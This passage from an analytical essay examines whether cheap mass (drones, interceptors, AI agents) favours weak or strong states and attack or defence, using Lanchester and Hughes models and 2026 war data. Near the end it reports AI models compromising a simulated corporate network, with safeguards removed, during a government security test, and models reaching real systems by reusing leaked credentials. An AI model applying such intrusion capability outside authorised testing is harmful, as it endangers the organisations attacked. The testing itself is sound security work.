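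The thesis's figures imply a price of about $40,000 for Skydio's X10. At that price, 4,000 drones a month would be worth $1.9 billion a year, while the 3 million first-person-view drones Ukraine produced in 2025, at $300 to $400 each, were worth about $1 billion. One American company could therefore produce more by value than all of Ukraine's first-person-view drone makers did in 2025. The X10 is much more capable, but an army that needs to replace thousands of drones a day can't use it in the same way. The United States has plenty of industrial capacity, but very little of it makes drones cheaply without Chinese parts.

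### Chips and the number of AI agents

Anyone can copy an open-weight AI model within hours, but running thousands of copies at once takes chips and electricity. Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* reports that in September 2026, OpenAI used about 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. If all the agents ran throughout, they did 880,000 hours of work. A rival with the same model but chips for only 1,000 agents would need at least 880 hours, or about 37 days, to do the same work if it divided evenly. Some of the agents probably duplicated each other's work, so a smaller team might lose less time. Still, a shortage of chips can delay a follower by weeks even after it has the model.

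A great power could almost certainly find enough chips for one such run, but doing many at once would be difficult. By Epoch AI's count, the United States has received about seven times as much new AI computing capacity as China since 2022, and all other countries together have received 18 percent of the world total. If American and Chinese companies used their chips in the same way and equally efficiently, the Americans could carry out about seven large runs for every Chinese one.

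Spare capacity is also becoming scarcer. In June 2026, Bogaart and colleagues summarised an informal Epoch AI estimate that the world's capacity to produce tokens was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand was growing about tenfold. A government that wanted to run a hundred thousand agents in a crisis would have to take chips from paying customers, and a country with more chips could do this with less disruption.

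Chips differ from drones in that using them doesn't destroy them. For any kind of equipment in steady production, the number available is roughly:

number in service = number made per month × average months in service

NV reports that Russia had about 6,200 Gerans in reserve in October and was making about 6,000 strike drones a month, so its reserve equaled about one month's production. A rival that matched Russia's rate of production could build an equal reserve in about a month. AI chips last for years, so a country that matched the American rate of production tomorrow would still be behind by the number of chips American companies had already installed.

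Fast growth makes that head start less valuable. If capacity is growing three- to fourfold a year, two-thirds to three-quarters of it is less than a year old. A follower that matched every addition would soon be close behind, but few countries could afford to. Bogaart and colleagues project that the largest cloud companies will spend $770 billion on capital investment in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. At the 2026 rate, they would spend as much in half a day as all of Ukraine's first-person-view drones cost in 2025.

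The United States can also restrict supplies. Its November rule on Chinese companies' use of American chips abroad resembles China's withholding of batteries. China can obtain open weights without anyone's permission, but it needs foreign chips to run as many copies as American companies can, at least until its own factories catch up.

### Would drones guided by language models favour rich states?

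Carnegie AI Safety's *LLM-Powered Drones Could Reverse the "Democratization of Warfare"* argues that if drones and AI models eventually merge into one weapon, the advantage would return to the superpowers. Today's AI-guided drones use narrow software that recognises objects and steers. The article predicts that a large language model (LLM) will sit above that software and plan the whole mission, so that one person could direct a swarm in ordinary language. The model's plans would be only as good as the information it received about the battlefield. The United States and China have satellites, aircraft and intelligence agencies to supply that information, while most other states have nothing comparable. In 2024 the American military's Maven system was combining 179 live feeds.

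According to the article, small language models are cheap enough for poorer states to put on their drones too, but this doesn't affect its argument, because a model with poor information will choose poor targets.

Onboard hardware is still at a much earlier stage. The article's example of current technology is TFL-1, a Ukrainian module that costs $150 to $620. The pilot marks a target on the screen, and the module guides the drone through the last part of its flight if the radio link fails, but it doesn't plan anything. Even this limited module adds about 40 to 200 percent to the price of a $300–400 drone, and fitting it to 3 million drones a year would cost $450 million to $1.9 billion. A poor state can afford this for some of its drones but perhaps not all.

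Running a small language model on a drone already looks feasible. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 3.5 gigabytes at four bits per parameter. Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano Super, a small computer for robots, has 8 gigabytes of memory and went on sale for $249 in December 2024. Models of this size lose a lot of general knowledge, as the results for distilled Qwen models showed, but finding a truck does not require graduate-level science. The low price of the hardware does not show whether such a model would be reliable enough to choose targets.

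The reply is therefore right about the cost of the model, and the argument depends on how much information a mission needs. A drone hunting vehicles on a known road can get most of what it needs from its own camera, but one looking for mobile missile launchers across a large country needs information from satellites or spies about where to start, which would give the superpowers a real advantage. They would still have to get that information to the drone. Information loaded before launch goes out of date during the flight, and sending updates requires a link that the enemy can try to jam. The article suggests directional optical links, which would add cost and complexity.

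Rich states do not own all the useful data. Powers mentions an agreement that gives Britain access to Ukraine's battlefield data for developing AI drone swarms. Britain is wealthier and has nuclear weapons, but it went to Ukraine for years of drone-war recordings that it did not have itself. The claim that language models will reverse the spread of military power is still a forecast about weapons that no army is known to have used on a large scale.

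### When numbers help the weak and when they help the strong

Cheap mass does most to narrow the gap between strong and weak powers when a fairly small number of weapons is enough to achieve the goal. The Houthis disrupted Red Sea shipping without anything like Russia's factories, because shipping companies will change their routes to avoid even a modest risk. Making ten times as many drones would not have gained them ten times as much. In a long war of attrition, additional weapons remain useful, so the larger producer has an advantage unless its rival makes a much greater effort or has generous allies, as Ukraine does.

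The advantage of producing the most also depends on how quickly designs change. Russia's big state companies adapt slowly, but according to Just Security they may be good at mass-producing a proven design. Ukrainian brigades rework up to half of the drones they receive before using them, and units sometimes wait months for equipment that is out of date when it arrives. While designs keep changing, a large stockpile loses value and a small, adaptable industry can compete. If drone designs stabilize, as rifle designs did, competing with the biggest factories will be much harder.

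A state without large factories also needs time and a willing supplier. Ukraine took three years to go from thousands of small drones to millions, and it could do so because its army held on and Chinese companies kept selling parts to both sides. A country facing invasion by a drone superpower might have only weeks, and no way to replace imported parts. In a short war, the weapons and production lines each side has at the start matter more than what it could eventually build.

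The same distinctions apply to AI. A small state with a downloaded model and a rack of chips can do almost as much damage to a poorly defended network as a superpower can, if a single agent can break in within a few hours. But the state that can run the most agents should finish first when the task is to search millions of lines of an enemy's code for flaws, or to speed up a whole weapons programme.

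If the United States and China copied each other's designs, they would still differ greatly in how much they could produce and run. China would have the advantage in drones because it makes most of the world's supply and many of the parts its rivals need. The United States has seven times as much computing capacity as China and would have the advantage in AI agents for as long as that lead lasts.

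## How far can numbers make up for quality?

Large numbers can make up for a lot of quality, as long as most of the weapons can get into the fight. Military analysts have two standard models for working out whether many drones would beat fewer, better weapons. In Lanchester's model, which describes gunfire, each extra unit adds more than the one before. In Hughes's model, which describes missiles and drones, a few extra shots can turn a harmless attack into a disastrous one. The 2026 war with Iran fits neither model very well. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) reported stopping more than nine-tenths of the drones Iran sent, but American forces used up their best interceptors about six times as fast as the factory had been making them.

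### Lanchester's square law

Lanchester (1916) argued in *Aircraft in Warfare* that an army gains more from its size when soldiers fight with guns instead of swords. In a sword fight, each man mostly faces one enemy, and the larger army's extra men wait behind the line. With guns, each soldier can shoot at any enemy in range. The larger side then benefits twice, because it fires more shots and the enemy has to spread its shots over more targets.

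Suppose Blue has *B* units that each put *b* enemies out of action per hour, and Red has *R* units that each put *r* out of action. Blue loses *rR* units an hour and Red loses *bB*. The two sides are equal if they lose the same fraction of their forces, so that *rR*/*B* = *bB*/*R*, which rearranges to:

*bB*² = *rR*²

Each side's strength is therefore the effectiveness of one unit times the square of the number of units. If 100 exquisite systems are each nine times as effective as an ordinary one, their strength is 9 × 100² = 90,000, the same as that of 300 ordinary systems (300²). If an exquisite system costs three times as much as an ordinary one, equal budgets produce a draw. If it costs four times as much, the same budget buys 400 ordinary systems, with a strength of 160,000. The cheap force then wins with √(160,000 − 90,000), or about 265, of its units left. In general, a unit that is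 *q* times as effective has to cost less than √*q* times as much to be the better buy.

Lanchester's own example was the machine gun. If one machine-gunner does damage as fast as 16 riflemen, then under the square law it takes 250 gunners to replace a battalion of 1,000 riflemen. The number is 250 rather than about 63 (1,000 divided by 16) because the enemy aims at each gunner the fire it would otherwise have spread over four riflemen. Each gunner therefore lasts a quarter as long as a rifleman and does only four times as much damage in his lifetime.

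The Strategist's *Geek of the week* applies this reasoning to a force of fighter aircraft with a 27-to-1 advantage in quality over China's. Slightly more than five times as many Chinese aircraft would cancel that advantage, since √27 is about 5.2. If China improved its aircraft enough to cut the advantage to 9 to 1, it would need only three times as many.

### When the square law fails

The square law holds only if all the units on both sides can see and reach each other, and if they switch to a new target as soon as they destroy the old one. When units fight one against one, or fire into an area without seeing what is there, the linear law applies, and strength is effectiveness times numbers. When both sides fire blind, a larger force still fires more, but it also gives the enemy more to hit, which cancels half of its advantage.

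The winner can depend on which law applies. Under the linear law, the 100 exquisite systems have a strength of 900 and the 400 ordinary ones a strength of 400, so the exquisite force wins with about 56 systems left. The exquisite system is then the better buy at any price up to nine times that of the ordinary one, compared with three times under the square law.

Commanders can sometimes choose which law applies. Lanchester imagined 100 machine-gunners facing 1,200 riflemen. At long range, where both sides fire at an area, each gunner counts as 16 riflemen, so the gunners win by 1,600 to 1,200. If the riflemen rush to close range, they may lose half their men on the way, but the square law applies once they arrive, and the remaining 600 have a strength of 360,000 against the gunners' 160,000.

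Lanchester expected aircraft to fit the square law even better than armies do, because they can attack from above and below as well as from every side. *Concentration and Asymmetry in Air Combat* (Horwood, MacKay and Price, 2014) checked this against data from several air campaigns and found that air combat does not obey the law. The same numbers produced different results for attackers and defenders, and outnumbered defenders did better by spreading out their fighters and using them sparingly. The square law probably overstates what numbers can do.

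Small drones undermine another assumption, that both sides can shoot at each other. In *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, Davis (2025), an American colonel, calculates that a drone pilot hidden in a trench can attack an approaching tank six times before the tank's gun is in range. He also estimates that one Javelin anti-tank missile costs as much as more than 130 first-person-view drones. Even if only one drone in ten succeeds, the drones have 13 times the effect for the same money. This calculation counts successes per dollar without squaring the number of drones, and it works because the tank can do so little to the pilot. Davis thinks the square law still applies in the short period when troops gather to seize a position. Before and after that, gathering soldiers together only makes them a better target.

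### Hughes's salvo model

Missiles and drones arrive in bursts, or salvos, and a defender can shoot them down, which is rarely possible with bullets. Hughes (1992), in *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat*, built a model of sea battles around these two facts. For one salvo:

units lost = (incoming shots − shots stopped) ÷ hits needed to put one unit out of action

Incoming shots are those that would hit if not stopped, and a negative result counts as zero. Suppose four air-defence sites can each stop ten drones, and two hits disable a site.

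| Drones in the salvo | Stopped | Hits | Sites lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 0 | None |
| 44 | 40 | 4 | 2 |
| 48 | 40 | 8 | All 4 |
| 50 | 40 | 10 | All 4, with two hits to spare |

An attacker that sends 40 drones achieves nothing, but one that sends 48 destroys everything. The defender's investments have equally abrupt effects, since a fifth site would let it stop up to 50 drones.

Numbers are valuable in this model too. According to the abstract of *A salvo model of warships in missile combat* (Hughes, 1995), a fleet with twice as many ships matches one whose ships each have twice the striking power, defences and toughness. At equal budgets, then, the better ship is worth buying only if it costs less than twice as much.

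The threshold rewards whoever strikes first, because a salvo does so much damage at once that the victim may have little left to reply with. Hughes found that in the carrier battles of 1942, one carrier's aircraft could put about one enemy carrier out of action. At that rate, a fleet of three carriers that attacks a fleet of two first disables both and loses nothing. If the fleet of two attacks first, only one of the three is left, and the weaker fleet now has the advantage. With gunfire, where damage builds up slowly, the fleet of three would win, losing the equivalent of about three-quarters of a ship.

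A defender near the threshold has its own reason to shoot early. If 50 drones are about to attack the four sites, destroying ten of them on the ground saves all four. Destroying ten of 30 would save nothing, because the sites could have stopped all 30 anyway.

Hughes calls a battle "unstable" when the stronger side can easily lose it, which happens when firepower is large compared with the ability to survive. This can lead to crisis instability, which is a separate problem, because two sides that can each disarm the other with a single salvo both have reason to fear waiting. Hughes's remedies were tougher ships or more of them. Cheap mass can therefore make striking first more tempting, as when thousands of drones are aimed at four costly sites, or less tempting, as when hundreds of cheap, scattered launchers leave the enemy too many targets to destroy at once.

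The model is crude because it assumes that defences work perfectly until they reach capacity and then fail completely, and that incoming shots are spread evenly over the targets. Hughes thought it useful for comparing ship designs but almost useless for predicting a battle, because nobody knows the right inputs beforehand.

### The air war over the Gulf

A war with Iran tested both models in 2026. After the United States and Israel attacked on 28 February, Iran fired drones and ballistic missiles at Israel, American bases and the Gulf states. The defenders' most important weapons were two American systems, Patriot and THAAD, both of which can stop ballistic missiles.

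According to Horowitz and Kahn, the UAE alone had reported 689 drones, 174 ballistic missiles and 8 cruise missiles by 2 March. At about $35,000 each, the drones cost Iran roughly $24 million. A Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million, so firing one at every drone would have cost $2.8 billion. It would also have taken more interceptors than the roughly 600 Lockheed Martin built in 2025.

The UAE's defences held as the attacks continued. The Global Filipino Magazine's *UAE intercepts 186 ballistic missiles and 812 drones amid Iranian attacks* gives an early official count of 812 drones, of which the defenders shot down 755 and 57 (7 percent) landed in the country. By a later count, published by the radio station Hit 96.7, they had stopped 1,342 of 1,422 drones. Between the two counts, 23 of 610 drones got through, or slightly less than 4 percent. Two of 238 ballistic missiles had hit the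 UAE by the later count, and 15 had fallen into the sea.

These figures come from a government reporting on its own performance, and outsiders have often doubted such reports. Inkstick's *Behind the Persistent Myth of the US Army's Patriot Missiles* (2026) argues that the Patriot has failed persistently through years of American wars. But drones that get through are hard to hide in a crowded country, and Park's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* also describes interception rates across the region as high but imperfect.

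If the figures are roughly right, Hughes's threshold did not appear in its pure form. A few drones got through from the start, and the defences never suddenly collapsed. One reason may be that the attacks shrank. The UAE faced about 230 drones a day in the first three days. Janes reports a total of 1,977 by 31 March, and The National's *Live updates* (2026) gives 2,256 by 8 April, or about 35 a day between those dates. Iran also seems to have come to rely less on drones over the UAE, where they fell from 79 percent of the attack at the start to about 72 percent in early April. Horowitz and Kahn had expected Iran to rely more on drones as it lost missile launchers.

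The drones that got through still did serious damage. One drone attack killed six American service members. By 10 March, according to FPRI (2026), an American think tank, Iranian missiles and drones had knocked out a large early-warning radar in Qatar and several THAAD radars in four countries. Small Wars Journal notes that the United States has received only 13 THAAD radars in total. In Hughes's model, the defences could stop many shots but had very little staying power, because one or two hits on a radar can blind a whole battery.

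### Running out of interceptors

The limit that mattered was the number of interceptors in stock. According to Small Wars Journal, the United States began the war with 2,330 of its newest Patriot interceptors and used between 1,060 and 1,430 in the first 39 days. President Zelensky said the Middle East used more Patriots in three days than Ukraine had used in four years. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in May that American forces had fired more than 200 THAAD interceptors to defend Israel, about half their stock.

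The fighting stopped on 8 April with a two-week pause. Stars and Stripes (2026) reports that a tentative ceasefire in June soon collapsed and that American forces were carrying out heavy strikes again on 29 July. By then, analysts at CSIS estimated that the United States had 759 to 827 Patriots left, and 234 to 278 THAAD interceptors out of 452. Army Times (2026) gives the same estimate as a loss of 65 percent of the Patriots. Three days before those strikes, *The interceptor crisis behind the Iran war pause* (Crissy, 2026) linked a lull in the war to the Pentagon's warnings about its stocks.

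The shortage spread to places Iran never attacked. In late August, PBS News' *AP exclusive* (2026) quoted officials who called the lack of American interceptors in Europe "beyond critical" and worried about a Russian attack. Gulf News' *Iran war has burned through 65% of US Patriot missiles, analysis says* puts the number of Patriots used at about 1,500. At the 2025 rate of production, replacing them would take two and a half years, even if every new missile went to the United States. Lockheed hopes to make 2,000 a year by 2027, which would cut the time to nine months.

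Park judges that Iran's attacks caused casualties and extensive damage to bases but did not weaken American and allied operations. The air defences therefore worked, and Iran launched less in the renewed fighting than it had before April. But a stock of interceptors, like one of Hughes's air-defence sites on a larger scale, stops nearly everything until it runs out, so an enemy that can estimate how many are left has good reason to keep firing. Park expects the United States and its partners to take more risks by letting some weapons through.

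### What the cost-exchange ratio leaves out

The cost-exchange ratio is what the defender spends to stop an attack divided by what the attacker spends to launch it. For a Patriot interceptor against a Shahed drone, it is about 114. The ratio omits most of the factors that determine who wins, although commentators often treat one this high as proof that the defender must lose.

Comparing the cost of an interceptor with the cost of a drone omits the value of the target. Suppose a drone is heading for a radar worth $50 million, and a $4 million interceptor has a 90 percent chance of stopping it. Firing prevents an average of $45 million in damage, so it is well worth the money even if the drone cost far less than the interceptor. The same reasoning applies to Davis's figures for the Red Sea. The United States spent $5 billion in a year fighting the Houthis, whose drones cost as little as $2,000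 each, while the attacks added $200 billion to the cost of world shipping. The spending would have been a bargain if it had reopened the route, but Davis complains that it made no measurable difference.

The ratio also leaves out the size of each side's budget. The Trump administration asked for $95 billion for munitions in its 2027 budget and another $21 billion in a war supplement. Stopping 1,000 drones with Patriots would use up about 3 percent of the combined request. A country with Ukraine's income could not fight that way for long, but the United States can afford a bad ratio for much longer than its factories can keep up with orders. When the factories fall behind, the main loss from firing an interceptor is the damage done by a later missile it would have stopped. Park sees no good alternative to Patriot and THAAD against ballistic missiles, so every Patriot fired at a drone makes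 a missile attack more dangerous.

The defender's losses also go beyond the price of the interceptor. FPRI estimates that the coalition's early losses and the munitions it fired in the first four days came to roughly $20 billion. That total includes radars, 11 Reaper drones and three American fighters that a Kuwaiti jet shot down by mistake. At the Habshan gas complex in Abu Dhabi, debris from a successful interception started fires, injured three people and halted operations.

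Finally, a defender can destroy drones before they are launched. One bomb on a warehouse can destroy dozens that would each have needed an interceptor, and Horowitz and Kahn think this ratio explains why American forces gave priority to Iran's launchers. A successful campaign against launchers could explain the fall in attacks on the UAE, though Iran may also have been saving weapons for a long war. Hidden launchers are difficult targets. Armstrong, in *Salvo Combat With Area Fire*, describes an earlier model of a battle between ships and missile trucks ashore, in which the trucks have little protection but are partly concealed. If the attacker has to fire at an area, something like Lanchester's linear law applies. Each launcher it destroys leaves fewer for the next shot to hit, so the last launchers take far more shots to destroy than the first.

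### Cheap interceptors

The most direct way to improve a bad cost ratio is to use a cheaper interceptor. Ukraine's Sting interceptor drone can cost as little as $1,000 and has reportedly stopped 80 to 90 percent of its targets, according to an Ohio State University article. The same article gives the Patriot a success rate of over 90 percent against Shaheds, so the Sting is nearly as reliable at one four-thousandth of the price.

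| Interceptor | Price per shot | Cost-exchange ratio against a $35,000 drone |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot | About $4 million | 114 |
| Coyote, a small American interceptor | $125,000 | 3.6 |
| Sting | From $1,000 | 0.03 |

On these figures, the Sting reverses the ratio. If it had met the 689 drones of the war's first three days and stopped 80 percent of them, about 138 would have got past the first interceptor. If defenders had had time to send a second interceptor after each of those, with the same chance of success, about 28 drones, or 4 percent of the total, would have got through. The defence would have used about 827 interceptors and spent less than $1 million, against Iran's $24 million. Even if the real price of an interceptor were $10,000, the defence would have spent only about a third as much as Iran.

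That calculation overstates the case for the interceptor because it leaves out the radars that find the drones and the crews who fly the Stings, and it assumes that a trained team is always near the drone's path. A Patriot battery can protect a much larger area than a Sting team can, so a country with long borders would need many Sting teams. The success rates are also reported figures from a war in which both sides advertise their weapons. By February 2026, interceptor drones were making most of the Shahed interceptions around Kyiv, which is better evidence that the idea works.

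Small interceptors can't stop ballistic missiles, so the Gulf states would still need Patriots. But cheap interceptors can save the Patriots for those missiles, which would have helped a great deal in March. Russia's jet-powered drones are harder to stop, but they probably cost more to build than propeller-driven ones. So even where cheap interceptors fail, they may force the attacker to spend more on each drone.

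## Does the spread of cheap mass favour attack or defence?

Cheap mass seems to favour the defender when the attacker has to take ground, and the attacker when the aim is only to do damage. In software, it is less clear which side benefits. AI helps both attackers and defenders find flaws, but it has probably helped attackers more so far because many organisations are slow to fix them.

### Why easy attack makes everyone less safe

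A state that arms to protect itself may frighten its neighbours, who arm in turn and leave it no safer than before. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. In 1978 Robert Jervis argued that its severity depends partly on whether attack is easier than defence. Where defence is easier, a state can make itself much safer while threatening its neighbours only slightly, and arms races tend to die down. Where attack is easier, even a state that wants only to keep what it has may attack first for fear of being attacked.

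Jervis asked whether a dollar spent on attack achieves more than a dollar spent on defence, and how much a side gains by moving first. Like most later writers, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, use "offense-defense balance" only for the comparison of spending. They also mention scholars who doubt that easy attack always makes war more likely. James Fearon, for example, suggested that easy attack makes the result of a land war harder to predict, which could deter cautious leaders.

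### A hard thing to measure

Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann proposed measuring the balance between attack and defence by dividing the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If an attacker has to spend $3 million to defeat a defender that spent $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1 in the defender's favour. This differs from the cost-exchange ratio. Shaheds are far cheaper than the Patriots that stop them, but Iran could not have occupied a Gulf town with Shaheds, however many it had.

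Critics doubt that anyone can define the balance precisely. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) describes a long disagreement over what belongs in it. Some scholars count only military technology, while others add doctrine and geography. Some apply it to single campaigns and others to whole wars. The balance also varies between pairs of states in the same period. For centuries France and Germany could invade each other more easily than France and Britain could, because of the English Channel.

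Another difficulty is that the same weapon can be used to attack or defend. In 1940 Germany organised its tanks for fast attack, putting nearly all of them into ten independent divisions that could race ahead of the infantry, while France spread more of its tanks among its infantry units. Drones are at least as flexible, since a pilot can use the same first-person-view drone against an advancing vehicle or against the trench that vehicle is attacking.

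Tests of the theory are also limited. Fearon complained in a 1997 draft paper, *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, that efforts to check whether offensive advantage causes war had fallen behind the theorising. Leaders often misjudge the balance, usually by overrating attack. Bressler and colleagues list several invasions that were supposed to be quick but turned into years of attrition, including Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941 and Iraq's invasion of Iran in 1980. Rosato (2026) argues in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma* that great powers always face the security dilemma and almost always respond by competing. If that is right, cheap mass could change how wars go without much changing how hard great powers compete.

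It may be easier to say which way a new technology moves the offence-defence balance than which side the balance favours. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that people use the term for the likelihood of attack, the amount of damage and the difficulty of the job, among other things, and concludes that asking which way the balance moves is probably more useful too.

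### What happens when both sides grow

Most of the theory treats the balance between attack and defence as fixed for a given era. Garfinkel and Dafoe ask what happens to it when both sides have more. Their question applies to cheap mass because falling prices let both sides multiply their weapons at once.

They treat the result of an attack as a function of what the attacker invests, *A*, and what the defender invests, *D*:

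expected success = *F*(*A*, *D*)

Success can be anything that matters to the attacker, such as the number of soldiers who break through a line. The ratio for a chosen result is *D* divided by the smallest *A* that achieves it. This inverts Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio, so a higher number means attack is easier. Garfinkel and Dafoe's main point is that the ratio can change as *D* grows, even if the weapons stay the same.

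Their model of a ground invasion shows how. Suppose a border has ten points where an attacker could strike, at most 1,000 soldiers can usefully fight at any one of them, and the attacker needs twice the defender's numbers to break through. The defender does not know where the attack will come, so it spreads its soldiers evenly. The attacker sends 1,000 soldiers to each of as many points as it can.

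With 1,000 soldiers on each side, the defender has 100 at every point. The attacker sends all 1,000 to one point, loses 200 and gets 800 through. With 5,000 on each side, the defender has 500 at every point. The attacker can still send only 1,000 to any one point, and loses all of them wearing down the defenders there, so none get through.

| Defender's soldiers | Number who break through if the attacker has as many | Attackers needed to get 1,000 through | Ratio for success |
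|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 800 | 1,400 | 0.71 |
| 2,000 | 1,200 | 1,800 | 1.11 |
| 3,000 | 1,200 | 2,800 | 1.07 |
| 4,000 | 800 | 5,000 | 0.80 |
| 5,000 | 0 | No number is enough | 0 |

When both sides' forces grow, the attacker benefits at first and the defender later. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling, or OD-scaling. While forces are small, the defender's line has many weak points, and a bigger attacker can exploit more of them. As forces keep growing, the defender eventually covers every point so well that surprise no longer helps. The Maginot Line, France's chain of border forts, did not extend along the Belgian border, and cost seems to have been an important reason. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that if France and Germany had both spent twice as much, the defence would have done noticeably better in 1940.

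The pattern appears if a fully covered point is almost impossible to break, the defender eventually has enough resources to cover every point, and until then the attacker can benefit from a single gap. The model is very simple, with identical points, no reinforcements and one round of fighting. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that more realistic assumptions about reinforcements and losses did not remove the basic mechanism, and a 1991 model with several dozen parameters also produced it.

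### Flaws in software

Garfinkel and Dafoe apply the same idea to zero days, which are software flaws that the program's makers and users do not yet know about. Suppose a system has *N* flaws, the attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds and fixes *D*. If each searches at random, the attacker can expect to have this many that the defender has missed:

zero days = *A* × (*N* − *D*) ÷ *N*

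If there are 100 flaws and each side finds 10, the attacker ends up with 9 zero days. That number peaks at 25 when each side finds 50, then falls to 9 when each finds 90 and to zero when each finds them all.

When both sides get better search tools, attackers benefit until defenders have found about half the flaws. But if the tools are similar, both sides may also find the same flaws, which helps the defender at every level of effort because the attacker can't use a flaw that both have found. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore regard the short-term effect of automation as ambiguous. In the long run, they expect defenders to win if defenders can find most of their flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones.

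### Missiles and drone swarms

Missile defence probably does not follow this pattern. Suppose an attacker fires *A* missiles, the defender fires *D* interceptors spread evenly among them, and each interceptor has a probability *P* of destroying its missile. If every missile that survives hits its target, then:

expected hits = *A* × (1 − *P*)^(*D*/*A*)

If each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of stopping a missile and the defender fires two at each missile, 4 percent get through on average. That is 4 hits from 100 missiles and 40 from 1,000, even though the defender has also fired ten times as many interceptors. To keep hits from rising with the size of the attack, the defender would have to fill the sky with interceptors so densely that nothing could pass. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt this is possible, because the interceptors would get in each other's way and might destroy one another.

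The result depends on counting hits rather than the fraction of targets lost. The same share of drones gets through in both cases, so a country with ten times as many targets would lose the same fraction of them. But most countries are adding factories and airfields more slowly than their enemies are adding drones.

Garfinkel and Dafoe are more hopeful about defence against drone swarms. Defending drones could hover around a target, coordinate with each other and attack several intruders in turn, so they might eventually cover every approach. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this plausible but far from certain. They were writing in 2019, when no military was known to be developing an armed swarm.

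Ukraine's interceptor drones only partly support that hope. They are cheap enough to buy in huge numbers, which removes one obstacle to full coverage. But a crew usually has to fly each one at a single target, so they work more like the interceptors in the missile formula than like a hovering swarm.

### The front line and the country behind it

The front in Ukraine seems to be at the far end of the curve for ground invasions. In the whole of 2022, Ukraine made at most about five first-person-view drones per kilometre of its 600-mile front. Its 2026 output is 23 to 26 per kilometre every day. Some of those drones never reach the front, but few vehicles can now cross open ground there unseen.

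Davis uses the military researcher Jack Watling's term "zone of contestation" for the ground where neither side can find and hit the other from a safe distance. Troops who gather there are easy targets whether they are attacking or defending. Davis quotes Watling's conclusion: "I don't think it's a defense-offense issue."

That is right about the weapon, but the two sides have different tasks. An attacker has to cross the zone, while a defender can stay dispersed and under cover until somebody tries. If neither side can move, the side that wanted to keep the existing line gets most of what it wanted. This favours whoever currently holds the ground, including an invader who has already taken it.

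The stalemate at the front does not prove that OD-scaling is at work, because the unusual conditions Bronk described, such as thinly spread armies, could also help explain it. Drones have sometimes helped an advance too, as they did for Russia in Kursk and for Ukraine in early 2026. In both cases the attacker hit supply routes the defender had not covered. If both sides' drones keep multiplying, such gaps should become rarer, unless new designs open others.

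Long-range strikes look much more like the missile case. By the Ukrainian military's count, 255 of Russia's jet-powered drones got through in the last full week of November 2026. If Russia launched twice as many and Ukraine had twice as many interceptors, about 510 would get through. An army can concentrate its defences along a front, but not around everything worth hitting in a large country. Russia has the same problem defending against Ukraine's long-range drones, and it has far more territory to cover.

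Cheap drones seem to have made conquest harder and bombardment easier. A state that fears invasion may therefore be safer, while one that fears coercion may be worse off, and many states fear both. Glaser and Kaufmann's measure would not capture the change in bombardment, because they defined the offence-defence balance in terms of taking territory.

### Landing on Taiwan

Taiwan would be easier to defend against invasion than a land border, because troops arriving by sea can land in only a limited number of places and landing is harder than crossing a field. If the invasion model has five landing places instead of ten border points, and the attacker needs four times the defender's numbers instead of twice, the defender can block every landing with 1,250 soldiers instead of 5,000.

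Garfinkel and Dafoe use the 1944 Normandy landings as an example. The Allies spread false information about where they would land, which forced Germany to scatter its troops. Even so, the Allies suffered several times as many casualties as the Germans, and at one beach they had nearly as many troops as could fit. Cheap sensors would make such a surprise much harder today, because an invasion fleet has to gather before it sails and the sensors could detect it then.

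In *Revisiting the offense-defense balance*, Cogan and Panda assess Taiwan's drone strategy using four indicators derived from Glaser and Kaufmann, including cost and how each side uses its forces. They conclude that drones can strengthen the defence by increasing China's losses, complicating its supply and making a war's outcome harder to predict in advance. That uncertainty could deter an attack even if the drones would not stop one.

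The advantage depends on Taiwan buying drones at a reasonable price, continuing to make them during a war, changing its doctrine and coping with Chinese countermeasures. Wartime production may be the hardest of these conditions to meet, given China's control over the supply of parts. China is also quickly building up its own drones, so Cogan and Panda regard the balance in the Taiwan Strait as shifting over time rather than fixed by geography.

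China could also bombard the island or try to cut off its shipping instead of landing, and either would require only some of its weapons to get through. Drones that make an invasion look hopeless might therefore push China towards bombardment or a blockade. Garfinkel and Dafoe name blockades and aerial bombing among the cases that still need this kind of analysis.

### Which side of the curve is software on?

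The clearest recent evidence that cyberattacks can be cheap comes from a British government test. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models took over its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168, so $1 million would pay for nearly 6,000 attempts at that price.

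According to the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network's design had been through a security review, and its builders had not deliberately left a way in. That makes it a better test than the small, weakly defended network that a model first beat in April. But the institute tested the models without the safeguards that limit hacking in the public versions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching, and that an error in the setup gave the models a head start. The test therefore shows that a careful design may not be enough if nobody is on guard, but it doesn't show that the same models would get into a well-defended company.

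Defenders have cheap AI labour too. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. A proof can rule out a whole class of flaw at once, leaving none for an attacker to find, whereas searching for flaws removes them one at a time. Such proofs used to take a great deal of labour. The proof for seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years.

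The proofs have limits. Some cover only inputs up to a certain size, the 123 libraries are a tiny part of the world's software, and a proof about code does not protect a company whose staff have leaked a password. Leaked passwords are a common weakness. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that models from several companies reached real systems during security tests over the summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

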